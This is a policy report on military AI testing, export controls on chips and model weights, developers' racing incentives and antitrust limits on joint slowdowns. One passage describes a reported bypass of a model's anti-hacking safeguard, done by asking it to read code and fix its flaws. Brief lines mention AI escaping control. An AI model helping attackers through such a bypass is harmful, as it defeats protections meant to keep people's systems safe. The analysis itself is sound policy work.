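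Estimates of the benefit differ enormously. In 2012 *USA Today* reported an estimate from the programme's office that the vehicles had saved up to 40,000 lives. That is hard to believe, since about 6,500 American troops had died in Iraq and Afghanistan from all causes by then. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan compared army units as their vehicles changed, and found that replacing lightly protected vehicles with armoured Humvees saved lives. They also found that replacing those Humvees with mine-resistant vehicles, which cost about three times as much, made no appreciable difference. Christopher Lamb and Sally Scudder defended the programme, arguing that troops were much more likely to survive an attack in the newer vehicles. Commanders may also have sent the best-protected vehicles down the most dangerous roads, which would hide some of the benefit in a comparison of units.

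Even for a truck, with years of casualty records, experts could not agree on how many deaths the delay had caused. Lamb and Scudder's account implies that the 27 months of delay led to far more deaths than the rollovers did, while Rohlfs and Sullivan's implies that the delay led to few, because the armoured Humvees had already provided most of the protection.

### When delay costs more than a defect

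A rough way to decide whether to test a system before fielding it is to compare the lives that testing would lose and save. Suppose that fielding the system now would save *b* lives a month on balance, that testing would take *T* months, and that testing has a probability *p* of finding and fixing a fault that would otherwise kill *d* people a month for *L* months. Testing first then loses more lives than it saves, on average, when *bT* is greater than *pdL*. For example, if the system saves ten lives a month, three months of testing would lose 30 lives. An even chance of removing a fault that would kill two people a month for a year would save only 12 on average, so the troops should get the system now.

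The values of *d* and *L* explain why the mine-resistant vehicles were safer to rush than most military AI. A rollover is obvious, a driver can slow down on a bad road, and mechanics can change one vehicle model without touching the others. A language model's fault may stay hidden for months, and every copy of the model has it. An operator who has seen a hundred good answers will probably trust the next one, as the Patriot crews trusted their screens.

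Speed is often the better choice for drone defence at a remote base, because the threat is already there and a jammer that fails usually does limited damage. The case for speed is weaker near a civilian airport. It is weakest for AI that proposes targets, since troops can keep using their existing methods and nobody has published an estimate of *b*. Hegseth's rule that slowness is the bigger risk makes no distinction between these cases.

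Officials can also avoid part of the choice by fielding a system while they are still testing it, as Gates's officials did. They could give a new model to a few units for work where mistakes are easy to correct, and keep it out of targeting until the results come in. This shortens *L* without adding much to *T*, but only if somebody has the staff to collect the results and the authority to withdraw the model.

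### Britain's rules for dependable AI

Britain's Ministry of Defence set its rules in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936) in November 2024. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, their standard for military AI is "appropriate human oversight", which is about as vague as the American phrase. But they have a much wider scope than the American rules, covering AI throughout defence, including planning tools and other software that is not a weapon. A model that recommends targets therefore needs an assessment even if a person fires the weapon. Each major defence organisation must name a senior officer responsible for its use of AI, and teams must assess ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life.

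Britain also has a firmer legal basis for reviewing weapons. It has ratified a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires a legal review of every new weapon. The United States has not ratified it and reviews weapons as a matter of policy. A British minister who wanted to move faster could loosen JSP 936 but could not lawfully drop the review. The American system has stronger formal arrangements for testing, because Congress established a test office by law that reports to it every year, and Britain has no direct counterpart.

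A British case also shows how a safety check can fail while everyone appears to comply with it. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The Ministry of Defence, its main contractor and an independent adviser had finished a formal safety assessment of the fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the assessment had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft because the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe. He also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation for distracting the ministry from safety.

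## Whether export rules make AI development safer

Unlike military testers, who check whether a system works, export officials mostly consider who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. Supporters still expect export rules to make AI safer, because the rules can keep dangerous systems from hostile states and slow foreign developers who might otherwise push American developers to rush.

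### What needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of dual-use goods, software and technology. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item's listing and its destination. Exporters can ship most unlisted items without a licence, unless the destination is under embargo, the government has blacklisted the buyer, or the exporter knows of a forbidden use such as making chemical weapons. The 2018 export control act also lets officials notify one company by letter that a particular product needs a licence, as Egan explains in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Officials can send this letter, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, without changing the list or telling the public.

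For AI, the position in December 2026 was roughly this:

| Item or activity | When it needs a licence |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips and servers | For China and some other countries, for Chinese companies anywhere, and for five countries where officials fear that buyers will pass them on |
| Unpublished know-how, such as chip designs | When the list covers it and the destination is a restricted one |
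| Model weights | Only for an embargoed country, a blacklisted buyer or a forbidden use, or after an "is informed" letter |
| Advanced chips that Chinese companies use remotely | Above a set amount of computing power |
| Answers to prompts from abroad | Unsettled |

When a laboratory shares controlled know-how with a foreign employee, the rules treat this as an export to the employee's own country, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents and refugees are exempt, so the rule mainly affects staff on temporary visas. An employee can use a controlled chip without a licence but may need one to see its design.

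### The exemption for published information

Export rules generally do not apply to unclassified software and technology that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. Research results are also exempt if the researchers intend to publish them. European and British rules have similar exemptions. The state can hardly stop foreigners from getting what is already public, and licensing science would raise free speech problems.

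Export law no longer applies to model weights once a developer posts them for anyone to download, because the exemption treats them as published. If weights are controlled, a developer that sends the same file privately to a safety laboratory in Singapore may need a licence. The rules are therefore most lenient about releases that nobody can reverse. Open release has safety benefits, since any researcher can examine the model, but those benefits are not why the exemption exists.

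Export rules can also make it harder to share safety findings. A published paper on why models deceive their users can go anywhere. But a careful researcher would rather share a working method for defeating a model's safeguards privately with a few people, and that may require a licence. Computer security researchers faced the same problem after 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, added hacking tools and related know-how to its control list. Researchers objected that they could no longer warn a foreign company about a flaw in its product, and in 2017 the group exempted the disclosure of vulnerabilities and the response to attacks. The US Commerce Department later adopted that exemption. It may not cover a flaw in a model's training, and extending it to AI would be a small and useful change.

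The Commerce Department could also narrow the exemption for published material. Since 2020 it has applied export controls to certain files for 3D-printing guns even when somebody posts them online, and it might try the same with the weights of a dangerous model.

### Encryption in the 1990s

In the early 1990s the State Department treated strong encryption software as a munition, on the same list as tanks and missiles. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked officials whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, along with a paper explaining it. They told him he needed a licence. In 1994 officials allowed the export of a textbook with printed encryption code, but not of a floppy disk with the same code.

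Bernstein sued in 1995. The next year Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that source code (the text programmers write) is speech. She then held that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. President Clinton moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's list, but Commerce still required licences, and the lawsuit continued as *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It also found that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence and that no judge could review a refusal.

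The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges. In January 2000, Commerce loosened its rules, letting companies export most retail encryption products after a single technical review and letting anyone post source code after notifying the government by email. The rehearing never took place. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* says the debates that followed the encryption suits settled that the government can control intangible code. Regulators have acted on that view, but the constitutional limits remained largely unsettled.

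Meanwhile the rules had made software less safe. To get export permission quickly, American companies sold foreigners versions with short, weak keys. In 1995 a French researcher used computers at his workplace to break a key that protected a Netscape browser session, which took him eight days. The weak settings stayed in software long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many modern browsers and websites into using them, which exposed American users to a weakness that their government had once required in software sold abroad.

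Some of this applies to model weights. They are also files that anyone can copy, and strict American rules would give customers a reason to use foreign models. The Ninth Circuit panel's complaint about unlimited discretion applies more strongly to a private letter than to a published list.

The speech argument applies poorly to model weights. The panel limited its reasoning to source code, which people read. Nobody reads a model's billions of weights, and they look more like compiled machine code, on which the panel did not rule. No court has accepted the separate claim, for weights, that training expresses a developer's values.

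Encryption also mainly protects the people who use it, whereas a capable model can help an attacker as much as a defender, so there is more to gain by keeping it from a hostile state. A student could write Snuffle alone, but training a leading model takes thousands of chips. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls only work where physical chokepoints exist, because inspectors track goods by serial number. By that test, officials can control chips but not weights. That is true once a copy of the weights gets out, but weights that never leave a developer's own servers are also behind a chokepoint.

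### Model weights since January 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to control model weights directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the weights of certain advanced closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) to the export control list. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, exporters would need a licence to send closed weights anywhere in the world if training had used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold California later used in SB 53. ETO AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, which reproduces the text, shows that the rule also covered some weights produced abroad with equipment based on American technology. Companies from 18 allied countries were largely exempt.

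The 10²⁶ figure measures the computing used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. A developer that finds a more efficient method, or distils a rival's model, can reach the same ability with far less computing. BIS also did not control published weights, so a company could have avoided the rule by publishing its model's weights.

Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before most of it was to take effect. Industry and American allies had protested, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The entry for weights went unenforced, but BIS did not formally remove it until 19 November 2026. No list entry now covers weights as such, so officials have to rely on general restrictions or an "is informed" letter.

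### The order against two Claude models

On 12 June 2026 Commerce sent Anthropic such a letter. It covered Fable 5, then the company's newest public model, and Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted for selected customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic had to get a licence before sharing either model with any foreign national anywhere, including those on its own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

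In this case, officials were concerned about a safeguard. Anthropic wrote in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government apparently knew of a way to bypass Fable's protections against misuse for hacking. The company said it had received only spoken evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had been unwilling to address the concerns (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The public cannot easily judge between these accounts because the government's letter did not describe the danger.

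Whoever was right, nationality was a poor test for this danger, because an American criminal could use a bypass as easily as a foreign spy could. The order also got in the way of people who might have helped. Britain's AI Security Institute had worked with Anthropic to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. A ban on every foreign national would, on its face, have kept the institute's British staff and any Anthropic engineers on temporary visas from using the model to study the reported flaw. On a literal reading of the rules, Anthropic could have escaped the order by publishing the weights, which would have been much more dangerous than leaving the model in service.

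It is also doubtful whether Anthropic was exporting anything. When somebody abroad sends a prompt, the weights stay in the United States and only an answer leaves. The Harvard Law Review calls the question unsettled. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), Commerce had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export as long as they cannot download it. Lawfare notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests members thought existing law did not go that far.

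The government's better argument is that some of the model's answers might themselves be exports, because export law covers information needed to develop controlled items, including software for cyberattacks. Lawfare reasons that a ban on all foreign use would then depend on whether Anthropic's filters work, since there is little left to control if they reliably stop such answers. On this reading, export law gives a developer a reason to build good filters, because they would be its best defence. Anthropic complied with the order, and Commerce lifted it on 30 June, which left the legal question open.

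### Renting chips from abroad

Chips have been easier to control than models, but Chinese companies got around the rules by renting them. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, so a Chinese developer that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could use one in a data centre in Malaysia. It could also try to obtain chips through a foreign subsidiary, though officials had required licences for that since 2023. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes how they restated the requirement in May 2026.

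In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of breaking the rules. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used such chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. He also wrote that it had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

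The rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of the gap. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, which is unusual for an export regulation. The text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has these main parts:

- An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries.
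- A data centre that starts serving such customers after it has received the chips needs a licence too. One that already served them has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.
- Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and the exporter files reports.
- The remote-use rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social networks use to suggest products or videos.

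BIS will decide case by case on applications for remote use. It set the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. At 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese company below the threshold could therefore adapt or run a good model but not train a leading one in a useful time.

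A developer might get around the limit by renting from several data centres, each below it. BIS counts "linked" centres together, and training across unlinked ones is slow, so this would help more with running models than with training them. The recommender exemption is harder to police. A social media company could ask for chips to rank videos and then train a language model on them, and enforcement would depend on the data centre noticing.

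### Whether slower rivals mean safer AI

The new rule may delay Chinese developers considerably. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a worst-case forecast, and Commerce may still grant licences. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had already missed its November date for a new flagship model. One source partly blamed better defences against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought the chip rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On this account, the two American companies' own safeguards had slowed Z.AI before the November rule could have had much effect.

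Developers also adapt to shortages. On 23 November Z.AI released a smaller model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three or four times that size. If that claim is correct, a chip shortage will delay Chinese developers less than the raw figures suggest, and they will keep the more efficient methods when the shortage ends.

Even if the controls give American developers six extra months, they can use the time to test models or to build more capable ones. Aschenbrenner wanted a government project to spend part of its lead on safety, but export licences don't require companies to do so.

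American policy has not consistently aimed at a longer lead, either. In January 2026 BIS set terms for selling some advanced chips to China. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) allowed shipments of a product to China and Macau to reach half the volume that American customers received. That is hard to reconcile with gaining as much time as possible, though it may make commercial sense.

Export control also has the more direct benefit of making deliberate misuse by hostile states harder. BIS wants to keep these states from using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation. All of this is harder for a state that lacks the chips to train or run a powerful model, whatever American developers do with their lead. But export control does not prevent a model from failing when an approved customer uses it, and an allied army can receive an unreliable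 system in full compliance with the rules.

Export controls could make Chinese models less safe. A laboratory short of computing power may cut its safety tests before it cuts training, and it has more reason to distil another developer's model. Distillation can copy a model's abilities without the monitoring that the original developer runs alongside it. Nobody has measured these effects, and a weaker model with poor safeguards may still be less dangerous than a stronger model with good safeguards.

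### Safeguards as a condition of a licence

The Commerce Department can attach conditions to an export licence and punish an exporter that breaks them. So far, these conditions have mostly concerned customers and hardware. Under the January 2026 rule for chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security required buyers to screen their remote users. It also required an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it left the United States, to confirm that the chips matched the exporter's description. The rule did not require anyone to test the models that buyers would train on the chips.

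Adding a condition about a model's safeguards to export rules would not be a large change. The 2025 framework already offered better access to companies and countries that accepted certain safety and security measures, as the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The government came closer to such a condition when it lifted its controls on Anthropic's models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) cites a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that lists three promises Anthropic made before he lifted the controls: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for its present and future models, and to report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if the company broke these promises. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts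 export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* adds that Anthropic had strengthened the models' safeguards.

Anthropic made these promises to get an order lifted, but the threat behind them gives them much the same force as licence conditions. They are also vague. The promise to "address security risks" sets no test that Anthropic could pass or fail, so Commerce can decide later whether the company has kept it.

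Export rules can also weaken a safeguard, as they did with encryption keys in the 1990s. Commerce could, for example, approve the sale of a model to an allied army only if the developer gave up its power to suspend the service. The developer would find this condition difficult to challenge in court, because the 2018 act serves the broad purposes of national security and foreign policy and exempts Commerce's decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. The developer would have to show that officials had violated the Constitution or gone beyond the act altogether.

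A developer's main protection is that it can decline the licence and give up the sale. That works for a single foreign customer, but much less well against an order like the one in June, when a rule about foreigners also took a product away from Americans. Anthropic could accept Lutnick's terms fairly easily because they called for more security, which it had already said it wanted. A developer would have a much harder choice if it were told to weaken a safeguard while its main product was offline and its customers were leaving.

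## Whether a developer's safety commitments survive a race

A developer loses customers to its competitors when its product is offline, and loses them more slowly when it holds a model back for extra tests. If the competitors don't wait as well, caution costs the developer money and may not make anyone safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this worry.

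In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *μ*, the weight of capability, is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by lowering its safety level.

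A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here *e* is the team's enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which costs *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

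*s* = *μ*/(*ne*), or 1 if that is smaller.

When *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams each choose 0.2, which gives an 80% chance. If two teams both chose complete safety, each would double its expected payoff, but either could then do better still by lowering its own safety level.

The race is more dangerous when every team knows every other team's capability. The same settings then lead to disaster about 67% of the time with two teams and 83% with five. The leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so a smaller lead means less safety. AI developers publish test scores and watch one another closely, so this version is more realistic. Secrecy about capability would reduce the risk in the model, but Armstrong and colleagues note that it also makes agreements between teams harder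 to reach.

### How a government buyer changes the race

If the Pentagon divides its work among several developers, a rival's success costs the others little. An exclusive contract makes losing more painful, because the winner also gains the classified experience that helps it win the next contract. Blacklisting adds the loss of business with other defence contractors. Both plausibly raise *e*. With *μ* at 1 and no information about capability, the effect on the safety level is large:

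| Enmity *e* | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Nobody has measured *e* for a real company, so the table illustrates a direction and can't predict anything.

Hegseth's exclusion of Anthropic also directly penalised a precaution. The model can represent this if each unit of safety lowers a team's score by *k* points instead of one. The same calculation then gives *s* = *μ*/(*kne*), so doubling the penalty halves the safety level. Excluding a company should also reduce *n*, which makes the remaining teams more careful. But the Pentagon had cleared eight other companies for its classified networks by May.

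The model assumes that all the teams are alike and run a single race that ends in either success or disaster. Real developers release an AI model every few months and can learn from a bad one. *s* also measures only the chance of a disaster with the AI itself. That describes testing and security fairly well, but a ban on surveillance doesn't make an AI any less likely to escape control. The model therefore applies better to frontier safety frameworks than to the usage policy that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over.

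It also assumes that safety always slows a team down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) disputes this, describing what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, but it is plausible for practices that engineers care about and that take little time or money. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. Recruits' preferences help less when the buyer considers the precaution a defect.

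### Commitments that developers have already loosened

Several developers relaxed their limits on military work before the Pentagon demanded it. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its public policy but kept one on developing weapons. That November Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors, days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI. These changes fit the racing model better than the Race to the Top, but they don't prove that competition was the main cause, since developers would have reason to want military contracts even without a race.

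Frontier safety frameworks include provisions for competition. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has released such a system, announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

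In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that promise in version 3, released on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. In the new version, the company warns that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still expected to delay a model if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

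The argument for such clauses is sound. If a reckless company is about to release a dangerous model anyway, a careful one that stops may give up its influence and its safety research without preventing the harm. But each developer decides for itself when the condition is met, and has a financial reason to find that it is. OpenAI's rule that it must stay safer than the rival does restrain it, but only weakly if the rival is very careless. If every developer adopted the same rule, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

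California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, but it doesn't stop the developer from using an escape clause in that framework, because the developer would arguably still be following it.

### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic's refusal barely delayed the military's use of AI because OpenAI signed within hours, although moving classified work to another model took much longer. The refusal may have influenced the limits that OpenAI and Google say they kept.

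Anthropic had lost its Pentagon agreement and forecast billions of dollars in damage, but by September it was thriving. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a company that had been profitable for two quarters in a row, was preparing to go public and was outcompeting OpenAI.

A company can evidently keep a commitment despite a large penalty when most of its customers are civilians. A start-up that depended on defence contracts could hardly have done the same. Anthropic's results do not show that its refusal cost it nothing, because nobody knows what it would have earned without the exclusion.

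On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. Karpf doubts that the head of the company winning the race should decide how fast everyone goes. The leading company does have an interest in rules that preserve the current ranking, but it also has the most to lose from slowing down alone. Anthropic slowed down alone two months after the essay.

### The training delay of November 2026

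On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key passage. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly so that Anthropic could better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and that six weeks was "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

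No law required this, and the framework no longer contained the old promise to pause. It is the best evidence so far that a leading developer will give up time for safety while its competitors carry on. (The president might try to order such a run to resume, though the Defense Production Act suits that purpose badly.)

It is unclear how much time Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would now use its chips for later stages, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't check this. Another commenter thought an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That offers some protection, but it depends on someone being willing to take the risk.

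The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an estimate the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods during the delay with the models they have, and the next training run will benefit.

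By the same reasoning, it matters more how soon a developer can use a new model for research. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. The estimates for these and other measures all come from the AI Futures Project or from people using its model:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
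|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |
| 15% cap on the computing used for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year until the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself |

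The last figure is from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They propose having auditors verify how each company divides its computing, and shifting much of it from making models more capable to serving customers and studying safety. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the waiting periods through the same model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Their result roughly agrees with Lifland's but doesn't independently confirm it, since an error in the model would affect both. Lifland says the uncertainty is high.

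If the estimates are roughly right, the delay was more useful as a precedent than as a way to slow AI development. It may also have given Anthropic's security staff six full weeks to protect the model weights, a benefit that a forecast of capabilities doesn't measure.

Several developers would have to hold back together to have a larger effect. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI better. One measure he proposes for setting the limits is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but prefer other measures, partly because developers could game perplexity. Any such agreement also has a legal problem.

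### Why antitrust law makes joint restraint risky

American law lets a company slow down on its own, but the Sherman Act of 1890 bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing and plain limits on output, without considering whether they had any benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing harm to competition against benefits to it. A company that loses in court may have to pay three times the damage it caused, and the most serious violations are crimes.

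Safety is a poor defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to bid against one another on price, and argued that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. An agreement between AI developers to delay training looks similar, because its purpose is to bring products to market later than competition would.

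On 12 September, the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it. Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They claim that a slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less. They object only to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company slowing down by itself. The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that public statements of support amounted to a binding deal. Even so, companies' lawyers will be more cautious about such statements.

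Two senators had already offered a remedy. The Congressional Record for 13 July prints an amendment to the defence bill by Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican. It would let companies share information about serious AI security risks, and coordinate delays in training or release, under these conditions:

- They must act in good faith and only to reduce a listed risk, such as help with biological weapons, loss of human control, or theft by a hostile state.
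- Before a coordinated delay, they must tell the attorney general in writing which risk they are addressing and how far the restriction goes.
- If somebody sues, the companies must prove that they met the conditions.
- The attorney general can ask a court to stop them.

The notices would be exempt from public disclosure, so the public might not know that the leading developers had agreed to hold something back. The list of risks includes neither mass surveillance nor unreliable weapons as such, so the amendment would have protected a joint pause much better than a joint refusal of the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause. Without protection, such a refusal would be risky under antitrust law. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against private lawyers who had jointly refused to take court-appointed cases until the District of Columbia paid them more. Developers could argue that they were not seeking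 more money, but they would still be competitors jointly dictating terms to a government customer.

The Senate failed to take up its defence bill the day after the senators filed the amendment, so it did not vote on the amendment then. Gold reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year, before further negotiations. The companies then asked Congress and regulators for a broad one. The administration was hostile to the request, which Law360 covered under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A moat is whatever keeps new competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

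Ferguson's suspicion has a basis, since industries have often used safety standards to shut out competitors. But a company that would accept a common speed limit from Congress might reasonably also want permission to agree on one with its rivals while Congress does nothing.

Antitrust specialists mostly favour a smaller step. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), nearly all the contributors opposed a special exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether officials would challenge a plan. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* likewise argues that existing routes leave developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. This is probably right for sharing test methods or reporting attacks, but it is less reassuring for a joint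 pause, because a Justice Department letter doesn't stop private plaintiffs like the subscribers who sued in September.

The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. A permanent section of the act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies to meet a threat to national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. It could in principle support an agreement between AI developers to slow down, but only if the president wanted one.

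### Whether China would slow down

Even a lawful agreement among American developers would leave out their Chinese competitors. When Hegseth claims that "speed wins", he assumes that China will not wait. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The evidence on China supports part of this view.

The Chinese army is buying AI. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups won the most contracts, but about three-quarters of the 338 organisations with at least two contracts reported no state ownership. China is drawing on commercial firms much as the Pentagon does. In 2025 an American official told Reuters that Chinese military procurement records mentioned the developer DeepSeek more than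 150 times. A mention may only be a request for software that works with DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download.

DeepSeek's licence for its earlier models prohibited military use "in any way". In January 2025 the company released R1 under a standard open licence with no such ban. It may only have wanted a simpler licence, and the old ban would have been hard to enforce against the Chinese army. Chinese intelligence and mobilisation laws require companies to assist the state, and no Chinese developer is known to have publicly refused military terms as Anthropic did.

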